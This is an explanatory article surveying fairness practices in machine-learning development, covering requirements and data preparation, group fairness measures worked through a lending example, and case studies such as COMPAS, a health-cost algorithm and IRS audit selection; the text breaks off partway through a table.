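# Fairness practices across the machine-learning development lifecycle, from requirements to maintenance

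## The six stages, the measures of fairness and a worked example

Research on fairness in machine learning studies whether automated decisions treat people worse because of a sensitive attribute (a characteristic such as race, sex or age), and what developers can do about it. Most of this research concerns classifiers, which are programs that learn from a table of past cases, one row per person, and then sort new people into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. The subject drew wide attention in 2016, when the news organization ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating.

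### A chain of choices

A classifier is the product of many choices, most of them made before learning starts. A lender that wants to automate loan approvals, for example, first chooses a goal, such as fewer defaults, and the population the system will assess. It then assembles a table of past borrowers, in which most columns are features (facts known when the person applied) and one column is the label (the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict). A learning algorithm finds a formula that turns features into a score. A threshold turns the score into a decision, which determines whether the applicant gets the loan. These decisions also shape the next table, since the lender sees repayment only from people it approved.

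Unfairness can enter at any stage, and a fix at the wrong stage may do nothing. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give a hypothetical example. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She adds photographs of women until the data has equal numbers of both, and the errors fall. Her colleague's model for rating job candidates seldom recommends women. He also adds more women to his data, but nothing changes because his labels are human ratings, and the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones.

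Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, therefore recommend working back from an unfair result to the choice that may have caused it, changing that choice and measuring again. When they gave 37 graduate students who had already taken machine learning courses a 45-minute lecture on this approach and asked them to apply it, the students had trouble connecting harms to plausible causes. For example, one group blamed a child welfare tool's treatment of black communities on its coarse list of races (white, black, other), though no plausible mechanism links the two.

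### The catalog and its six stages

A fairness practice is any action during development meant to reduce, detect or prevent unfair treatment by the system. In *A Catalog of Fairness-Aware Practices in Machine Learning Engineering*, Voria, Sellitto and colleagues (2025) gathered such practices from the research literature and sorted them into six lifecycle stages. They conducted a mapping study, a review that collects papers by a fixed search procedure and sorts them into categories. Their search of Scopus, a database of scholarly publications, returned 650 results, of which 81 met their criteria. Following the references and citations of those papers brought the total to 135 studies. From these they extracted 414 candidate practices, which they merged into 28 because many were the same action under different names.

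| Stage | What the team controls | Practices | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | The goal, the population, the outcome to predict and the measure of fairness | 3 | 16 |
| Data preparation | The table: which people, features and labels it holds, and how much each row counts | 7 | 55 |
| Model building | The learning rule: the type of model and the quantity it minimizes | 4 | 44 |
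| Training and testing | The fitted score, the settings behind it and the step from score to decision | 6 | 38 |
| Verification and validation | Whether the finished model is good enough to use | 5 | 51 |
| Maintenance | The response to the system's effects on people, and to change in the world around it | 3 | 6 |

The papers add up to more than 135 because one paper can count toward several stages.

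These numbers measure how much attention the practices have received from researchers. Voria and colleagues illustrate each practice with an imagined application to COMPAS and leave measuring its effect to future work, so inclusion in the catalog doesn't show that a practice works. Maintenance has little coverage, with three practices drawn from six candidates in six papers. The search also required the word "pipeline", so a paper that never uses it could be included only through another paper's references or citations.

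The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of convention. Voria and colleagues based theirs on the engineer Andriy Burkov's seven-step life cycle. Black and colleagues start earlier, with a stage for asking whether to build the system at all, and separate data collection from preprocessing. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), a study of 204 code repositories that use fairness libraries, uses a nine-stage workflow. Some practices in the catalog could also be assigned to other stages. Causal analysis appears under both data preparation and validation, and pooling several datasets, which is listed under maintenance, is a form of data preparation done later in the life cycle.

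Most of the technical literature uses a coarser division into three categories. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 341 publications, defines them by what the developer alters. Pre-processing alters the training data, in-processing alters the learning procedure, and post-processing alters the outputs of a trained model. Pre-processing belongs to data preparation and in-processing mainly to model building, but sources disagree about post-processing. Voria and colleagues place it in training and testing, while *Assessing and Enforcing Fairness in the AI Lifecycle* (Calegari, Castañé and colleagues, 2023) places it in the phase where a team deploys, tunes and monitors the model.

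The choice among the three often depends on what the developer can access. Pre-processing works with any type of model because it is finished before learning starts. In-processing, which has received the most research, requires changes to the learning algorithm. Post-processing needs only the model's outputs, so it suits a team that bought its model. But it may also need each person's sensitive attribute when the decision is made, and Calegari and colleagues warn that the law may not permit that.

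### A lender with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. In group A, 360 would repay and 240 would default; in group B, 160 would repay and 240 would default. The base rate, the share of a group whose label is favorable, is thus 60% in A and 40% in B. The training data and the test data (cases held back to measure the finished model) both have this make-up. A model trained in the ordinary way, with no attention to fairness, produces these decisions on the test data:

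| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repayers approved | 306 | 104 |
| Repayers refused | 54 | 56 |
| Defaulters approved | 72 | 36 |
| Defaulters refused | 168 | 204 |

The model correctly classifies the approved repayers and the refused defaulters. They total 306 + 168 + 104 + 204 = 782 people, so the model's accuracy is 78.2%.

Deleting the column that records the group would be an ineffective way for the lender to make the model fair, according to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), because other features often predict the group. Such a feature is called a proxy. *A step toward building a unified framework for managing AI bias* (Rana, Azizul and Awan, 2023) gives the example of zip code, which is linked with race. Developers therefore look at what happens to each group, whatever columns the model uses. Most measures compare one of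 the following rates between groups.

| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | Approved ÷ all applicants | 378/600 = 0.63 | 140/400 = 0.35 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 306/360 = 0.85 | 104/160 = 0.65 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 72/240 = 0.30 | 36/240 = 0.15 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Approved repayers ÷ all approved | 306/378 = 0.81 | 104/140 = 0.74 |
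| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ all applicants | 474/600 = 0.79 | 308/400 = 0.77 |

Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for a person who repays, and S for the group. The statistical parity difference is the gap between selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B) = 0.63 − 0.35 = 0.28.

When the difference is zero, the model satisfies statistical parity, also called demographic parity. Some researchers prefer the ratio of the same two numbers, called disparate impact. Here the ratio is 0.35/0.63 = 0.56, well below the 0.8 threshold of the "80% rule" in the legal literature.

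The equal opportunity difference leaves out the people who would default and compares true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = 1) = 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20.

A creditworthy person in group B is refused 35% of the time, and one in group A 15% of the time. Equalized odds is a stricter condition, from the same paper by Hardt and colleagues. It holds when both the true positive rates and the false positive rates are equal:

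P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The lender's model fails both conditions, by 0.20 and 0.15. Researchers often combine the two gaps into the average odds difference, ½[(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (TPR_A − TPR_B)], which here is 0.175. Gaps with opposite signs can cancel, so a model with gaps of +0.20 and −0.20 would score zero, the ideal score.

The model's accuracy differs by only two points between the groups, but the kinds of errors it makes are different. In group A, most errors are loans to people who default, while in group B, most are refusals of people who would have repaid. A team that compared only accuracy would miss this difference.

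A paper's choice of measure therefore matters a good deal. Hort and colleagues found 109 different measures in the 324 publications that ran experiments. Statistical parity difference was the most common, with 136 uses, ahead of equal opportunity with 91. Of these publications, 45% used only one measure.

### Why the measures conflict

A perfect predictor would approve every repayer and refuse every defaulter. Its true positive rate would be 1 and its false positive rate 0 in both groups, so it would satisfy equalized odds. But it would approve 360 of 600 people in group A (60%) and 160 of 400 in group B (40%), so its statistical parity difference would still be 0.20.

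More accuracy cannot close this gap. A group with base rate p has the selection rate p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If equalized odds holds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, and the difference in selection rates comes to

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR) = 0.20 × (TPR − FPR).

This is zero only when TPR equals FPR. So when base rates differ, a model can satisfy both conditions only if it is as likely to give a loan to a defaulter as to a repayer, which makes it useless for predicting repayment.

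Hardt and colleagues use the perfect predictor as an argument against statistical parity. They add that a lender could satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill will when data on one group is scarce. In the example, the lender must approve 252 people in group B to reach a selection rate of 63%. Only 160 people in the group would repay, so at least 92 of those approved will default.

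The argument depends on the label, though, because equal opportunity and equalized odds treat the recorded outcome as the truth about a person, and the record may be distorted. Suresh and Guttag mention the use of arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Where the police arrest one group more readily, a model can have equal error rates and still reproduce that bias. Statistical parity avoids this problem because it does not use the label, but it also ignores real differences. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where a law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

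The COMPAS dispute turned on another pair of measures. ProPublica had compared error rates. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, answered with predictive parity, the condition that the positive predictive value is equal across groups: of the defendants rated high-risk, about the same share of each race went on to reoffend. Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova showed that the four quantities obey an identity,

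FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR,

where p is the share of the group with the predicted outcome. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, then FPR and TPR cannot both be equal. In her data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times as high even if the score caught the same share of reoffenders in both groups. (A "positive" in COMPAS is a high-risk rating, so a false positive hurts the person. In lending a positive is an approval, and the false negative is the error that hurts the applicant.)

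The same arithmetic applies to the lender. If its model had a PPV and a TPR of 0.80 in both groups, the false positive rate would be 0.30 in group A and 0.13 in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores, before any threshold turns them into decisions. One of their conditions is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that about 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have the predicted outcome. The others are balance conditions, under which people with the same true outcome have the same average score whichever group they belong to. All of these conditions can hold together only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and they can hold approximately only when one of those is approximately true. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores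 arise, so it also covers scores assigned by human judges and loan officers.

A team therefore has to choose which measure to satisfy, and it can't do so by mathematics alone. It should choose during the requirements stage, before anyone is attached to a particular model.

### Individual and causal fairness

All of the measures above compare groups, and a group average can hide arbitrary treatment of individuals. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines individual fairness as treating similar people similarly, where a task-specific distance measure determines who is similar. Finding that measure is difficult. For example, two loan officers may well disagree about whether a nurse with debts is similar to a waiter with savings.

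Causal fairness concerns how a sensitive attribute influences a decision. The best-known version, from *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) by Kusner and colleagues, defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. To apply this definition, a team needs a causal model that includes how the person's schooling, income and address would have differed in that world. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first choose which of the many possible worlds to consider.

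### The standard datasets

Three public datasets dominate the experiments. Adult covers 48,842 people from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains criminal defendants' records, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. German Credit covers 1,000 applicants for credit at a German bank. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of in-processing methods, describes the task as sorting these applicants into good and bad credit risks. Hort and colleagues found Adult in 77% of the publications with experiments, COMPAS in 51% and German Credit in 30%.

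None of these three datasets represents a real system very well. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) documented more than 200 datasets and questioned whether these three suit general use, citing contrived tasks, severe coding mistakes and old, noisy data. For example, many papers use German Credit to measure fairness between men and women, although nobody can reliably recover a person's sex from it.

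A subtler fault in Adult is its $50,000 income threshold. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the dataset from its original source with exact incomes, so that the threshold could be moved. In 1994, $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of income overall, but at the 88th for black people and the 89th for women. A model can therefore be accurate on those groups by predicting a low income for nearly everyone in them. An ordinary model reached 85% accuracy overall and 92.7% on women, whereas models are usually less accurate on disadvantaged groups. Enforcing statistical parity also reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. Ding and colleagues released replacement datasets built from newer census surveys, including an income task with 1.66 million rows. Hort and colleagues collected 324 publications with experiments, dating up to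 2022, and three of them used these replacements.

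## Requirements: choosing what to predict, for whom and by which measure

The goal of lending fairly is too vague to tell a lender's developers what to build. In the requirements stage, the team decides which outcome the model should predict, which facts about applicants it may use, which applicants it will score and how to measure its fairness. Work at later stages can make the predictions more accurate or more even between groups, but a team that finds it is predicting the wrong outcome has to return to this stage to change it.

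The catalog by Voria and colleagues lists three practices for determining requirements: asking people through interviews, surveys and workshops; stating the problem as several objectives at once; and reverse engineering an existing system. Nine of the 16 source papers for these practices focus on fairness in machine learning. Black and colleagues instead examine decisions about whether to build the system, what to predict, which inputs to permit and whom to score.

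### Whether to build the system

In what Black and colleagues call a viability assessment, a team asks what the policy goal is, whether a model would serve it better than the current decision process, and whether the organization has the data, money and staff to build and maintain one. A common flaw in such projects is that the team can predict an outcome without knowing what to do about it. For example, a lender can use a default prediction to decide whom to refuse, but not to identify who would have repaid a smaller loan.

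Black and colleagues found very little research on how to decide whether to build a predictive system, and few published accounts of how an organization made that decision. Researchers have proposed scoping guides and a rubric for judging whether such a system is legitimate. As of 2023, Black and colleagues knew of no evaluation of these proposals in practice.

### Health costs and health needs

A model's label, also called its target, usually stands in for something harder to record. A lender can't record creditworthiness directly, so it predicts missed payments. The graduate students in Black and colleagues' classroom study had trouble choosing a label. In the group working on organ transplants, some members defined the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would receive one. A model trained on records of past transplants can learn only the second task.

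The best-known case of a bad stand-in comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that selects patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such programs score about 200 million people a year. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year, without race as an input.

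The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. They compared patients of the two races who had the same score. The program looked fair on cost, since Black patients in the top 5% of scores went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But it looked unfair on health, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

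Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients as likely reasons. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates Black patients' need. No check that treated cost as the ground truth could have revealed this.

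Two different figures describe what a correction would do. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows the size of the gap, but no actual model produced that selection. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, identical except for the label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

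| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The model became better at finding sick patients, which was the program's purpose, though worse at finding expensive ones.

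Human review increased the share of Black patients enrolled much less than changing the prediction target would have. Doctors made the final enrollment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the same number of people by predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

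The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or training process. At equal scores, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. The new label may have a milder form of the same problem, since patients who seldom see a doctor also receive fewer diagnoses.

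A team can make such comparisons before it has a finished product. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method that compared bias in the same three labels using records of only 1,024 patients.

### A yes/no label or an amount

The form of a prediction target can matter as much as its subject. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses predictions to help choose whom to audit. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) trained models on about 71,900 tax returns that the IRS had audited at random. Ordinary audits would have been a poor source because they cover only people the IRS already had reason to suspect.

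One model predicted whether the taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200, and another predicted the amount. Both were random forests, which average many decision trees. For each model, the researchers estimated what would happen if the IRS kept its average audit rate at the time, 0.644% of taxpayers, and audited those with the highest predictions.

| | Yes/no label | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
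| Revenue recovered per year | $3.05 billion | $10.22 billion |
| Audits finding no significant error | 3.5% | 23.3% |
| Cost of the audits | $0.08 billion | $0.50 billion |

The yes/no model selected nobody from the top fifth of earners, although understatement becomes more common as income rises and the highest earners understate the largest amounts. It gave the highest probabilities to low- and middle-income taxpayers because their errors are easier to predict. The amount model moved audits toward high earners and came much closer to the selection a perfect predictor would make.

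The researchers also tried keeping the yes/no label and imposing fairness constraints between income groups during training. Revenue fell to $2.75 billion with statistical parity, $0.69 billion with equal true positive rates and $0.53 billion with equalized odds. The constrained models still selected too few of the highest earners for audit, and changing what the model predicted worked better.

Predicting the amount had drawbacks, though. With about 1.1 million audits a year, a rate of 23.3% means roughly 260,000 people would be audited despite having nothing significant to correct, compared with about 39,000 under the yes/no model. The audits would also cost four times the $125 million the researchers estimated the IRS was spending. Within that budget, the amount model recovered $2.2 billion and the yes/no model recovered $3.7 billion.

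When Black, Elzayn and colleagues ranked taxpayers by expected return per dollar of audit cost, all the models selected almost only people with low incomes. Auditing someone in the top tenth of incomes can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. This difference is partly a policy choice, since the IRS audits many poorer taxpayers by mail and treats a failure to reply as an admission. The budget is also a requirement, and it can undermine a good prediction target by favoring cheaper audits.

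The lender can similarly choose to predict whether a borrower will default or how much money it would lose. These targets would rank applicants differently, so the lender should compare the rankings before choosing a target.

### Permitted inputs and the population scored

A team may have reason to exclude a feature even if it improves prediction. Black and colleagues give the example of telephone access, which some courts' risk tools use to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing. Using it counts poverty against the defendant. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, objected to the company Upstart's use of educational details, such as the name of an applicant's college, in its lending model. In 2020 the two agreed to an outside investigation of the model.

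The choice of whom to score is easier to overlook than the choice of what to predict. A school system that predicts who will fail to graduate has to decide whether to score pupils in seventh, ninth or eleventh grade, and a model for eleventh graders comes too late for pupils who have already left school.

The choice of whom a requirement covers can also hide a disparity. Suppose the lender scores only applicants with a credit history, who make up 570 of the 600 people in group A but 280 of the 400 in group B. It approves 60% of the people it scores in each group, so its statistical parity difference is zero among scored applicants. But it has approved 342 of 600 applicants in group A (57%) and 168 of 400 in group B (42%). This 15-point gap shows up only if the requirement covers all applicants, not just those the lender scores.

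### Asking people, and taking old systems apart

The catalog's first practice, empirical elicitation, uses interviews, surveys, focus groups and experiments to find out what fairness should mean for a particular system. For COMPAS, Voria and colleagues suggest interviewing legal and domain experts about which features the model may use. For *Multi-Level Fairness Framework*, Sethia (2021) held nine interviews about three models at the Dutch bank ING. She found that people needed help to consider fairness at all, to specify it, and to discuss it with colleagues from other backgrounds. She built a digital workflow to provide this help and assessed it in four more interviews.

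A more systematic approach borrows from safety engineering, where analysts list the conditions that could lead to an accident before anyone builds the machine. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for fairness. A team maps the whole decision process, including the steps that people carry out. It looks for ways each step could treat someone unfairly, rates each hazard's impact (from "none" to "critical") and likelihood, and writes requirements to control it. At the lender, for instance, loan officers might be free to ask for extra documents and ask group B more often. A rule on when to ask would control that hazard, which no change to the model could fix.

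Broccia and colleagues discussed a constructed example with two focus groups, then applied the method to hiring at a machinery company and a public higher-education institution. They found hazards in up to 27% of the process elements. Staff considered the hazards relevant and most of the remedies appropriate, but warned that local circumstances could be an obstacle. The study relied on these opinions and did not measure whether hiring became fairer.

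People without AI expertise can also help set fairness criteria. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training to judge a credit model built on the German Credit data. In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants described fairness in their own words, saw eight standard measures, and then built criteria from a feature, a measure and a limit on acceptable unfairness. They could also invent measures or set rules for inputs, such as barring gender from contributing to the score. One participant's measure was the share of foreign workers with good credit but past late payments whom the model rated as good. A standard comparison of two groups would miss a concern this specific. Twelve participants had received a loan before and five had no experience with loans, so the sample may have included few people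 whom lenders had refused.

Reverse engineering starts from an existing product. Voria and colleagues propose reconstructing the design of COMPAS and redesigning it without the causes of discrimination. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace a system's bias to its source only because they knew the label as well as the inputs and scores, which suggests looking for all three. Outsiders seldom have that access to commercial systems. A team replacing its own system has it, but risks copying the old prediction target.

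### Several objectives at once

People asked about fairness often want conflicting things. In the catalog's multi-objective practice, developers keep each wish as a separate goal and look for the best available compromises. For COMPAS, the goals would be to make predictions as accurate and as independent of skin color as possible.

The idea is older than most research on fair machine learning. *"Fairness Analysis" in Requirements Assignments* (Finkelstein, Harman and colleagues, 2008) applied it to software companies whose customers compete for features. Suppose one customer asks for ten features and another for four. Building two for each is equal by number, but it meets 20% of the first customer's requests and 50% of the second's. Finkelstein and colleagues used multi-objective optimization to explore the trade-offs between such notions of fairness. This kind of search generates many plans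 and discards any plan if another is better on some objective and at least as good on the rest. The remaining plans form the Pareto front, where improving one objective makes another worse.

The same procedure works for predictions. Suppose the lender's team has its current model and three alternatives, with these invented results:

| Model | Accuracy | Equal opportunity difference | Statistical parity difference |
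| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 78.2% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Alternative 1 | 77.4% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Alternative 2 | 75.8% | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Alternative 3 | 75.6% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Alternative 3 drops out because Alternative 1 is better in every column. The other three are on the Pareto front, and arithmetic can't choose among them. But people who disagree about fairness in the abstract can now discuss whether closing a gap of 0.20 is worth 2.4 points of accuracy. (The penalties and constraints that produce such alternatives belong to model building.)

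### From a wish to a testable requirement

*A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) defines fairness requirements as explicit, verifiable statements that depend on context. Many requirements don't meet this definition. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) quotes one that a loan system treat applicants fairly whatever their financial background. Developers can't test this requirement, and following it literally would mean ignoring applicants' income and debts.

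A testable version for the lender could look like this:

| Element | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Group | All applicants in groups A and B, including those without a credit history |
| Measure | Equal opportunity difference: the gap in approval rates among people who would repay |
| Limit | At most 0.05, with a true positive rate of at least 0.80 in each group |
| Data | At least 5,000 recent applications that the team did not use for training, with known repayment |
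| Date | Before launch on March 1, 2027, and every three months afterward |

The current model fails, with a gap of 0.20 and a true positive rate of 0.65 in group B. The minimum of 0.80 prevents the lender from closing the gap just by refusing more creditworthy people in group A, which would help nobody.

A small test set cannot reliably show whether the model meets the limit. With the 1,000 applicants of the earlier example and true positive rates near 0.85, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 0.07, which is larger than the limit. With 5,000 applicants in the same proportions, the margin is about 0.03, so a measured gap of 0.02 or less would give reasonable confidence that the model complies.

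"Known repayment" is the most expensive part. The lender sees repayment only from people it approved, so it can't calculate the true positive rate from its ordinary records. To estimate it, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants regardless of score and accept the extra defaults, much as the IRS pays for random audits.

### Whether asking people changes the model

Practice falls short of this standard. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners about projects across 23 countries. Some practitioners at first confused fairness with accuracy. Teams documented fairness requirements inconsistently, stakeholders interpreted them differently, and teams often put deadlines and model performance ahead of fairness. Nguyen and colleagues used web searches to find 65 non-academic sources, such as industry reports and blog posts. The practices these sources described for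 managing fairness requirements were concentrated in data handling, model training and monitoring, which suggests that many organizations start considering fairness after they have chosen what to predict. Both studies rely on what people say and write about their work, and neither measured the resulting models.

Stakeholders' fairness requirements can contradict one another and may be unattainable, as Sethia accepts, and the impossibility results for fairness measures guarantee some conflicts. These conflicts are not a good reason to skip elicitation, because stakeholders disagree whether or not anyone asks them. If nobody asks, developers settle the disagreement themselves, perhaps by using whichever measure their software library offers. Elicitation reveals the conflict while changing course is still easy. It doesn't determine whose view should prevail, so the organization still has to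 name someone who decides and can answer for the decision.

A harder objection is that little evidence shows that elicitation changes the finished model. Sethia and Broccia and colleagues collected opinions about their methods, and Luo and colleagues had participants assess an existing model. None of them followed a requirement from an interview to a finished system and compared that system with one built without the interview.

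The health care and tax studies show that changing the target can have large effects, but researchers with unusual access to data found the better targets without interviews or workshops. The case for comparing several candidate targets is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular method of consultation. Consultation might still supply the candidates. For example, a nurse who knows that some very sick patients rarely come in could have questioned using cost as the label before anyone trained a model on it.

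## Data preparation: what to collect, inspect and keep

Once a team has decided what to predict, it collects a table of past cases, choosing which people and features to include. It then checks the table for faults and decides which rows and columns to keep. These choices limit what the model can learn. Of the seven data-preparation practices in the catalog by Voria and colleagues, four examine or extend the data without rewriting it: mining it for past discrimination, measuring its fairness and coverage, selecting diverse records, and drawing causal graphs. Two others, balancing and transforming, rewrite the table. The seventh, multitask learning, is a training method.

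### Three faults in the data

If the lender's model refuses too many creditworthy people in group B, at least three faults in the data could be the cause, and each needs a different repair.

Under-representation means the table has too few people from a group for the model to learn that group's patterns. If only 30 past borrowers in group B were self-employed, a few unlucky defaults could count against every self-employed applicant in the group. Collecting more records from the group fixes this problem.

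Unequal measurement error means a feature is less accurate for one group. If more people in group B earn part of their income in cash, the income column understates what they can afford. Collecting ten times as many rows would repeat the error. The lender needs a better measurement, or another feature such as bank deposits. Measurement can also go wrong for mundane reasons. Black and colleagues cite Marda and Narayan's study of a predictive policing system in Delhi, where mapping methods changed during development because the police department's software license had expired.

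Biased labels are recorded outcomes that are skewed against one group. Suppose the lender gives late payers in group A time to catch up but immediately declares those in group B in default. A model trained on these records learns to reproduce that unequal treatment. More records won't help, just as they didn't help the hiring model trained on biased ratings. Reid and O’Callaghan point out in *Ignorance isn’t bliss* that an AI system lacks the wider knowledge needed to tell bias from legitimate selection. The team has to correct the labels or predict something else, as in the health-cost case.

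The terms vary between papers. According to *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), researchers also commonly use "label bias" for unequal noise between groups, although random errors are not necessarily skewed in either direction.

### Splitting a gap into bias, variance and noise

To find out whether more data would help, a team can break each group's error into parts. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, imagine training the same kind of model on many random samples. A group's average error is then

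error = noise + bias + variance,

and the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in the three terms. "Bias" here has its statistical meaning and implies no prejudice.

| Part | Meaning | Remedy when it differs between groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Error that even the best possible model would make with the recorded features | Measure additional features |
| Bias | Error because the model's typical prediction differs from the best possible one | Use a type of model that can fit both groups |
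| Variance | Error because predictions change with the training sample | Collect more records, especially from the smaller group |

(For yes/no predictions, the formula weights the terms. Variance can even reduce error where the typical prediction is wrong, since an unstable model is sometimes right by luck.)

If noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap between them only by using new information or by making worse predictions than the best possible model. Many fairness methods involve this loss of predictive quality. Chen and colleagues argue that a team should first check whether better data would make the loss unnecessary.

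Variance is the easiest part to estimate, by retraining the model on resampled data. Noise and bias are hard to separate, but the team can estimate their sum from a learning curve. It trains the model on samples of increasing size n and fits the curve error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ, where δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose the lender's false negative rate for group B follows 0.25 + 2/√n. The rate is 0.35 with the 400 people in the earlier example and would be 0.27 with 10,000. Buying more records of the same kind would never bring it below 0.25.

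Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks. On the Adult dataset, the gap in false negative rates between men and women shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. From fitted curves, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 0.04 in false negative rates and 0.08 in false positive rates. They then looked for subgroups with unusually large gaps. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. The researchers suggested recording managerial jobs in finer categories, but did not test this.

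The second task was to predict deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only about 3% of the total and white patients made up 71%. A group's size is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a model will be for it. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Collecting more records seemed unlikely to help with these patients, so the researchers recommended adding lab results and fuller medical histories.

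The third task was to predict ratings from book reviews. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.358 for these reviews, compared with 0.224 for reviews of books by men. When the researchers added reviews of books by women and kept the number of reviews of books by men fixed, the error for books by women fell far below the error for books by men.

Chen and colleagues leave biased labels out of their analysis, which is a serious limit, since equal error rates can hide them.

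### More people or more features

A later study, *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness* (Zhang and Harman, 2021), found less support for adding rows. It compared adding features with adding rows of training data. Adding features improved fairness by 38% on average and also improved accuracy. Adding rows did not improve fairness, and could reduce it when the features were insufficient.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that in a book-review task, more features reduced the overall error but left the gap unchanged, while more reviews of women's books removed it. The two studies are compatible if their data had different faults. Extra rows help most while the learning curve is still steep, and rows from the smaller group help more than rows from all groups. A team with tens of thousands of records may gain little from another ten thousand of the same kind. Black and colleagues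 likewise report several studies in which a larger dataset did not always narrow the gaps in selection or error rates.

Newer evidence supports adding features. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) trained models on one feature, then added more until the models used every feature except the sensitive one. Total unfairness fell fairly steadily, but the shares of its two components shifted, and sometimes a component changed sign. A team that tracks only one measure could therefore see it get worse while the total improves.

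### Inspecting the table

The catalog's inspection practices differ in what they need and what they produce:

| Practice | What goes in | What the team computes | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination mining | Past decisions, sensitive attributes and the facts that could justify a decision | Decision rates for people in different groups who meet the same conditions | Subgroups with suspicious differences |
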